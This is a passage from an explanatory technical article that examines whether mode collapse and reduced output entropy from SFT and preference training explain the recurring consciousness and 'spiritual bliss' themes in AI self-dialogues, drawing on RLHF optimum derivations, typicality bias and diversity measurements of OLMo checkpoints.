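# Mode collapse and reduced output entropy as an explanation for recurring themes in AI self-dialogue

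## What is to be explained, and the explanation from reduced entropy

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In a self-dialogue, two instances of the same model respond to each other with no human input after the opening prompt. These conversations tend to end in the same few themes: talk of consciousness, repeated thanks, and farewells that never finish. One explanation is mode collapse, in which training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's outputs. On this account, a narrowed model that keeps receiving its own outputs settles on its few most probable themes.

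The question became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card, or test report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had connected two instances of the model and given them only short, open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their existence. They also discussed communication between AIs and wrote stories together, always in a warm and enthusiastic tone.

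The conversations then moved from philosophy to profuse thanks, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or blank space that stood for silence. They drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, and almost never included supernatural beings. Anthropic named this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish said that in very long runs the manic tone then fades, and many empty turns may pass before a single candle emoji appears.

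Anthropic also counted words and emoji over 200 conversations of 30 turns each. A selection:

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "dance" | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "love" | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| dizzy-star emoji | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
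| spiral emoji | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |
| folded-hands emoji | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |

The averages can mislead because one conversation can account for most of a total. An average of fifteen spiral emoji per conversation comes to about 3,000 overall, and one conversation contained 2,725 of them. All 200 conversations contain the word "consciousness", but no emoji appears in more than about two thirds of them. The subject is therefore close to universal, while the ecstatic style, as far as emoji measure it, varies a good deal between conversations.

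When the researchers let the instances end the conversation at any time, the instances did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language, emoji or silence appeared. An explanation therefore has to cover both the turn to consciousness, which comes almost at once and needs no long feedback, and the drift into bliss, which takes many turns and mostly disappears when the models can stop.

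The state doesn't require a free conversation between two copies of the same model, either. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. Anthropic has seen the state in other Claude models, and Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* that several current models from different companies still reach it. According to the system card, the state emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors". That rules out a design decision but not an unintended side effect of training, such as mode collapse.

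### Training, sampling and entropy

Developers build an assistant in stages. They begin with a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model that receives a question may well continue with three more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training raises the probability of responses that raters judged better than others. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on human judgments, scores the responses. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate scoring model. Preference training starts from a reference model and penalizes movement away from it. A tuned model is one that has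 gone through SFT, preference training, or both.

Developers combine these methods in practice. According to Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Meta trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping those that score best). Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4 using human feedback and Constitutional AI (training guided by a set of written principles), and also trained it to have selected character traits.

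A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches one.

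Output entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over its possible outputs for a given context. If the outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model is invited to talk about anything, and the only possible topics are consciousness, climbing, cooking and code. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If tuning raises consciousness to 0.7 and leaves 0.1 for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to these four probabilities would then raise consciousness to 0.94 and reduce the entropy to about 0.41 bits, without further training. The entropy would be the same at each step if climbing were favored instead of consciousness, because entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which topic they favor.

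Researchers can't list every response a model might give, so they estimate diversity from samples, and the result depends on which kind of diversity they measure. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, separates the diversity of a model's token-by-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs. Ten paraphrases of one idea differ in many tokens but hardly at all in content, so researchers measure semantic diversity, the difference in meaning among several responses to one prompt. They usually compute it from sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

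In statistics, the mode is the most probable value. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few high-probability responses when many acceptable ones exist. A chatbot that can produce only a handful of jokes has collapsed, but a model that always answers "4" to "2 + 2" has not, even though its entropy is very low, because only one answer is correct. Sources define the term differently. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, describes a loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* uses a purely numerical definition, a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in entropy.

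An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process moves toward from many starting points and then stays in. The simplest case is a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself at every step. In a cycle, the process passes through several states and returns to the first. The February 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from the MATS research program, gives examples of both in which the text repeats word for word. Two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began by discussing rock climbing and ended up sending each other the same line about gym grades over and over, which is a fixed point. In a run with the open model OLMo, one instance kept denying that it had personal desires and the other kept thanking it for its understanding, which is a cycle of length two.

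Most self-dialogues repeat more loosely than that. Sampling is random and the context grows with every message, so the exact state never recurs, but a theme persists. A thematic fixed point is a theme that, once reached, keeps coming back turn after turn. In a long farewell, for example, the models keep saying goodbye while the imagery changes from harbors to stars. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes "attractor-like basins", which are bounded regions of embedding space where a given model's late responses repeatedly land, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping offer the term as an analogy with the attractors of dynamical systems.

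### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"Entropy falls" can mean three things in this debate, and an argument that establishes one can seem to establish another.

For a fixed context, such as the opening prompt c, the entropy H(x₁ | c) measures how much the model's first reply x₁ varies across samples. At a given temperature, it depends only on the model's weights, which training adjusts. Mode collapse as defined above shows up as a fall in this entropy.

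Entropy can also fall within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. At turn t, the entropy of the next message is H(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where c is the prompt and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the messages so far. This can fall toward zero without any influence from human preferences, because a good text predictor assigns high probability to further repetition once a text is repetitive. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports an experiment in which two models exchanged messages from a variety of seed sentences, without system instructions or shared memory. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then continued the repetition. The experiment capped each message at 50 tokens, which cut sentences off in the middle, so the pattern may differ with longer messages. The AI-assisted forum post *the bliss attractor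 as entropy minimum* uses this fall in entropy within a conversation to explain Claude's bliss state, but does not measure it.

The spread of themes across many conversations is a separate quantity. To measure it, one runs the same setup a few hundred times, records the theme of each conversation and looks at the distribution. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later Anthropic tests, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, at about 72% of conversations for Sonnet 4 but only about 35% for Opus 4. The Opus 4 figure is much lower than the 90 to 100% in the original card, but that range covered a broader group of subjects, and the prompts differed. Any measure of spread also depends on how finely one sorts the themes.

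*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) treats diversity within a run and diversity across runs as separate outcomes, which is useful because one can be low while the other is high. If a model picks one of ten topics at random and never leaves it, the entropy of the topic drops to zero within each conversation after the first message but stays at log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, across conversations. Claude Opus 4 is closer to the opposite case. A single conversation moves through several subjects, from philosophy to thanks to silence, but different conversations end in similar ways.

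### The explanation as three claims

Different writers contributed parts of the explanation from mode collapse. In 2022, well before the Claude finding, the pseudonymous writer janus connected low entropy, "attractors" and RLHF in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. The connection rested on a mistake, for which janus later apologized. OpenAI had tuned that model on highly rated samples, not with RLHF. The post also dealt with one model completing text, not with two in conversation.

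Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, come closer. They studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and describe mode collapse as an attractor state of isolated conversation. Without fresh input or outside correction, they argue, agents fall back on bland, safe templates, and probability concentrates on these until the variation is gone. Their example is an agent that replied several times to a call for AIs to go on strike, each time with the same compliment on its "insightful architecture". This is thin evidence, since it is a qualitative analysis of one agent in one thread, and a crude posting script would leave the same trace. Wang and colleagues also use the term for a fall in entropy during a conversation, rather than one that training produces for a fixed context. Ko and Geiping report a related suggestion from earlier work, that without a human partner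 a model's character moves to the mode that training reinforced most.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) proposes another cause, a slight bias that grows as two copies of a model echo it. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the models may prefer such states or that the states may reflect a limit of the models' abilities. Another theory, discussed in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, is that the models relapse into base-model behavior.

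Spelled out, the explanation from mode collapse consists of three claims:

1. **Narrowing:** preference training lowers the entropy of a model's outputs.
2. **Convergence:** narrow outputs make self-dialogues settle into a small set of end states, whatever those states are.
3. **Theme:** the same narrowing accounts for theme specificity, the fact that a given model settles on particular themes and not on others.

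The narrowing claim is the easiest to test because it needs no dialogue, only a comparison of a model's outputs on the same prompts just before and just after preference training. Tuned models could well be narrow without preference training being the main cause. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and higher entropy in some RLHF models than in base models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds strong convergence already after SFT. It also finds that base models, under certain prompts, converge on preferred outputs as tuned models do, and it concludes that tuning reveals and amplifies an existing pattern. These results are a reason to separate the strict claim, that preference training causes the narrowing, from the looser claim that post-training in general does.

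Testing the convergence claim requires self-dialogues from models that differ in narrowness and little else. Successive Claude models are unsuitable because, as Bowman points out in *Claude Finds God*, they differ in their pretraining, data and fine-tuning all at once. Models with published checkpoints from each stage of training are much better suited. The main competing explanation is plain repetition. If any text predictor gets stuck in its own repetitions, a broad model will converge too, though perhaps later, and narrowness at most speeds up convergence.

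The theme claim is the hardest for reduced entropy to explain. A model that has collapsed onto climbing can have the same entropy as one that has collapsed onto consciousness, so a fall in entropy cannot by itself explain why one theme recurs rather than another. The explanation must also say which responses were already the most probable, or which ones raters and developers rewarded. When Fish discussed the original finding, he was not too surprised that two copies of Claude would run to some extreme, but he was surprised that it was overwhelmingly this one. His best guess was that the tendency might be "subtly stronger" than the others.

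## How preference training narrows a model's outputs

RLHF puts two aims into one objective: a high reward, which is the score from the model trained on human judgments, and closeness to the reference model. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution π over responses y that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses sampled from π, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

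### The optimum of the objective

The objective has an exact solution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that expression into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

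J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the one best distribution, and maximizing the objective means moving π toward it.

The constant Z disappears when one compares two responses a and b to the same prompt:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If both have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at 1.5, whatever the value of β. If the less likely answer has a reward higher by 0.1 and β is 0.02, its odds rise by a factor of e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148. Its probability goes from 0.4 to 0.99, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 bits to about 0.08. With β at 0.1, the same reward gap would multiply the odds by only 2.7. The change in odds depends only on the ratio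 of the reward gap to β, so the effect of a given β can't be judged without knowing the scale of the rewards.

DPO was derived from the same optimum, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) constructs cases in which the DPO and RLHF solutions differ. For DPO, then, the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but may get its size wrong.

### Concentration as the correct solution

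*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that, under common settings, a concentrated distribution is the optimal solution to the objective developers chose. If the optimal policy π\* itself puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, a better optimizer will only reach π\* more reliably. This differs from the common view that mode collapse results from a training failure, such as the optimizer getting stuck or the model exploring too little.

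Two properties of the formula support this. First, differences in reward enter through an exponential, so a small gap becomes a large ratio when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low setting, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰ and leaves effectively one solution. The optimum under an entropy bonus, which is commonly used to keep a model's outputs varied, contains the same exponential. Second, tied rewards preserve the reference model's bias. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to produce one good answer as another with the same reward, that ratio remains after training, and lowering β doesn't change it.

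The argument about tied rewards is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among answers with equal rewards, the optimum keeps exactly as much variety as the reference model had, so training preserves existing concentration without adding to it. This fits the conclusion of *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that tuning amplifies a pattern already present in the base model. Preference training can create new concentration only when rewards differ, and the work on typicality and majorities below shows that human preferences produce many such differences.

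### Training without an effective penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a different argument, about the path that training takes. They leave out the penalty and ask what happens when a model simply maximizes its average reward. Let pᵢ be the current probability of outcome i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the current average reward. In an idealized version of training, with continuous updates and no sampling noise, the ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

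d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so a more probable outcome gets a larger boost than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 belongs to bad answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying by their probabilities gives boosts of 0.15 and 0.10. The first answer's lead therefore grows, and its higher probability makes its next boost even larger.

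Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small grid where 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, and both outcomes earn the same reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model found both outcomes early in training, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus.

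Rare answers are also at a disadvantage because training uses a finite number of samples. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that an answer much rarer than one in K will usually be missing from a group of K samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01, for example, appears in about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups it receives no reinforcement, and it loses probability whenever the answers that did appear gain some. Lochab and colleagues also found that a toy model that started with equal probabilities for all correct answers still collapsed onto one, which was determined by chance differences in the early samples.

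Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong when training includes a KL penalty. For any β above zero, the optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the reference model, so the penalty counteracts the feedback loop. Even without a penalty, the equation predicts no drift if every possible outcome has the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. They are right that the penalty only opposes a pressure that remains in the objective, and some developers omit the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the final reinforcement-learning stage of the open model OLMo 3 used no KL penalty. However, that stage rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so it is only indirect evidence about open conversation.

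### Typicality bias

In open conversation there is rarely one correct answer, and many replies would serve equally well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters break such ties in favor of familiar text. They call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a measure of familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to a response, since base models learn what is typical from very large amounts of text. They write the reward as

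r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, α is the weight of typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, raters favor the more typical of two equally useful responses.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using that of GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave somewhat smaller estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

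Even when two responses are equally correct, the clearer and better organized one may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model, so part of the estimated α could reflect quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, and found that the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because it didn't hold correctness constant and because GPT-4, not people, rated one of the datasets.

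Replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favored text they could easily predict, whoever had written it, which made them seem to prefer their own writing.

The consequence for training follows from the exponential formula. Since exp(α log π_ref/β) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

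Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters, and its exponent is greater than one. The reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5, which rises to 2.25 with γ = 2 and to about 7.6 with γ = 5. A power of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. An even distribution would stay even under any power, so typicality bias can only enlarge preferences that the reference model already has.

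How large γ is in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole response. Their estimate therefore can't go directly into the formula, where it would give a power of nearly 30 with β = 0.02. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total, which gives a power of about 1.14 with the same β. This is a mild sharpening, comparable to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.88. It would be stronger for shorter responses or a smaller β. The measurements therefore support the direction of the effect much better than they support the claim that it is the main cause of mode collapse.

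### Majority preferences

Typicality is one reason raters share a preference, but any shared preference has a similar effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, examine what preference training does when raters disagree. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability that one response beats another. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing this gap by β and exponentiating raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β.

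Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one response, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the tuned model produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the following probabilities for two responses that the reference model finds equally likely:

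| Raters who prefer the response | Probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Even a slight preference among raters can make a feature dominate a model's outputs. If 55% of raters prefer a warm closing line to a plain one, a model at the optimum with β = 0.1 will write the warm one almost nine times out of ten. Slocum and colleagues predict that a tuned model will nearly always use the same one of two synonyms, even when people have no strong preference between them. By their formula, this requires at least a slight majority for one word, because an even split among raters would not favor either.

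Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which applies one weight, β, to two terms. One term rewards entropy, and the other rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Developers who want the model to move far from its reference must lower β, which also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the two terms separate weights, one of several methods for restoring variety. However, the table suggests that the loss comes from the penalty's small weight rather than the penalty itself, because at β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' shares exactly.

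Some of this sharpening is useful. In the preference dataset used for training, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. When one response is better and some raters misjudged it, following the majority corrects their errors. But the objective does not distinguish these cases from ones where people have different tastes.

### Why a non-zero probability does not prevent narrowing

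Even with KL regularization, the optimal distribution can be extremely concentrated. The standard objection is that an exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it rules out only a collapse in which some responses become impossible.

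The minority response in the 80% example still has a probability of about one in a million. Anthropic's 200 conversations of 30 turns contain 6,000 messages. If the model faced the same choice in every message, the chance of it giving the minority response even once would be about 0.6%.

Gaps of this size occur in real models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models were asked to pick at random among equally likely options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the top option and the others exceeded 14 nats (natural-log units), or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve a 14-nat gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the effect to post-training for instruction following in general, so it doesn't show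 that preference training in particular is responsible.

The reply also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Dymetman uses a toy model to show how training can miss it. The task was to write sequences of three symbols, chosen from 0, 1 and 2, in which the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify, and all nine received the same reward. According to the formula, the model should have kept them in their original proportions as β approached zero. But the model's choice of each symbol depended only on the one before it, so the third couldn't depend on the first. The easiest way to get the reward reliably was to repeat one symbol. The sequence 0, 0, 0 had a probability of 97% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. Entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, whereas an ideal model would have kept about 2.0.

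Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, but they also write one token at a time, and memorizing one good response is easier than spreading probability correctly over all the good ones. Dymetman presents this argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The argument also limits what GX-Chen and colleagues have established, because they explain why the target can be narrow, whereas in Dymetman's example the trained model is narrow even though the target is fairly broad.

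*ECHO* (2026) describes a simpler training failure, in which preference optimization can shift the model's internal state by the same amount for preferred and rejected responses. The training objective compares the two responses, so a shift common to both barely affects it. If the shift grows large enough to lift one token above those the model would otherwise have predicted, the model's vocabulary collapses, even though it still ranks new pairs of responses well. Penalizing the shift prevented the collapse in training runs up to three times the original length. Developers can therefore fix this kind of collapse without changing what they reward.

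### Fine-tuning data and chat templates

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, which can also narrow outputs. SFT minimizes the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the model's probability for each example response y. This average is lowest when q matches the distribution of the examples, so with enough data a model should become about as varied as the text it imitates.

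Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are, and compared the result with the same measure for the target data. They fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. Supervised fine-tuning made these models' answers more varied because the human answers were more varied than the models' original ones.

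The reverse happens when the examples come from few sources. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million example responses written by two other language models, and SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity. The "Instruct" version learned from a broader mixture of sources and was 38% less diverse than the base model after SFT. However, the two versions differ in more than their sources. Developers built the Instruct version on top of the Think version after its SFT, and only the Think examples contain written-out reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues ruled out the reasoning format as the immediate cause by making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which did not restore diversity.

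Narrowing during SFT carries over into preference training, because the SFT model typically serves as the reference model. Suppose a base model assigns two replies equal probability. Typicality bias alone, measured against that model, would leave them equal. If SFT first shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and typicality is then measured against the SFT model, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 widens the gap to 0.69 and 0.31.

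The format of the prompt also affects how varied a model's responses are. Tuned models normally receive their input inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. Across nine tasks, from answering questions to finishing stories, responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the responses were mostly science news with the template, but also included sports, health and politics without it.

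Preference training isn't necessary for this effect. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the only one of the five models trained with SFT alone, also gave more varied responses without the template in eight of the nine tasks. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. With the template, the entropy of the next token was lower early in the response, which suggests that the direction of the response is settled sooner. Yun and colleagues think that models learn during fine-tuning to treat the dialogue format as a cue for a certain kind of answer. This is supported by a model that they fine-tuned without any template, which gave varied answers to bare instructions. When models trained with the template were run without it, their responses won fewer comparisons on a standard test of quality.

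In a self-dialogue, the template normally stays in place throughout because each instance receives the other's messages as user turns. The models therefore write every message, including the one that sets the first topic, in the format that Yun and colleagues found produces less varied output.

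## How much variety tuned models lose

Early reports that tuning narrows a model's outputs rested on a few striking cases, such as those janus collected from text-davinci-002 in 2022. Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared models more systematically and found that RLHF made summaries less varied. Skobelev and colleagues point out that Kirk's team saw no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Researchers have since tested many more models, and the size of the loss they report depends on what they count.

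### Measures of variety

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average token entropy (the entropy of the choice of the next token) over a response, then raise 2 to the power of that average, in bits. The result is the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. Ten tokens can form 1,024 equally likely sequences at a branching factor of 2, but only about six at 1.2.

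The branching factor counts wordings, so a model that can phrase one idea in many ways may still score high. Other measures compare finished responses. For lexical diversity, Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct runs of one to five tokens in a set of responses and correct for length by dividing by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would give. For semantic diversity, they average the distance between the sentence embeddings of every pair of responses. The average is 0 when all the responses have the same embedding and near 1 when they have little in common.

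The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. For K responses, one fills a K × K table with the similarity of each pair, divides it by K, and computes its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K. These add up to one, so they can go into the entropy formula like probabilities:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all K responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Suppose eight of sixteen responses express one idea and the other eight express another. If the two ideas have unrelated embeddings, the score is 2. If their similarity is 0.7, the two non-zero eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is about 1.5. Two different answers to the same question often have embeddings about this similar, so the score can be lower than the number of ideas a reader would count.

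These measures usually describe variety among answers to one prompt. Researchers can also take one answer to each of many prompts and measure variety across prompts. A model that always tells the same story in response to a given prompt, but a different story for each prompt, has no variety per prompt and plenty across prompts. Variety across prompts is low if the model puts the same lighthouse keeper into every story. When self-dialogues that start from the same opening end alike, the model may have lost variety per prompt, while a theme that returns from many different openings suggests a loss across prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds of variety, but most later studies measure only variety per prompt.

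### Losses at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training stages. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. For most tasks, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 0.6. The versions belong to three lines of training. The Think and Instruct lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, and the RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over all tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

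| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced variety only slightly in the Think line, which had little left by that stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model has already collapsed, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to act on. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. The two lines lost their variety at different stages but ended with almost the same amount.

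The RL-Zero models show that a model can keep nearly all its variety through reinforcement learning, but they are much weaker assistants. On grade-school math problems, they got 50 to 61% right on the first attempt, against 93% for the final Think model.

Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

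| Task | Base | Final Think | Final Instruct | RL-Zero (general rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Contested values | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| General instructions | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Grade-school math | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The questions about contested values are probably the closest of these to an open conversation, and both tuned lines kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity on them. On the general instructions, the result depends heavily on the measure. The Vendi score barely moved, which would fit the result of Kirk and colleagues, but the average distance between responses fell by more than half.

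Temperature explains little of the loss. The developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, and lowering it to 0.6 reduced its semantic diversity by about 11%, so the comparison at 0.6 if anything slightly understates the loss.

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of two other sets of published checkpoints as the models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In the other set, which came from an openly documented RLHF project, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT. Adding either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, lowered it to 2.17.

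Preference training reduced variety in all five of these training lines, but SFT removed more in four of them. The evidence that post-training as a whole narrows a model is much stronger than the evidence that preference training in particular does.

Across all the models that Yang and colleagues tested, tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. The drop was largest in the first few tokens, in some cases from 12 to 1.2. The researchers tested whether those tokens affect the rest of the response by letting a large base model write most of each response, while a much smaller tuned model supplied one word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of the inserted words came early, and they were enough to bring the base model's branching factor down toward that of a tuned model. Yang and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly steers a model into stock openings, such as "Sure", and that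 the base model's continuations of those openings are already narrow.

### Varied wording and narrow meaning

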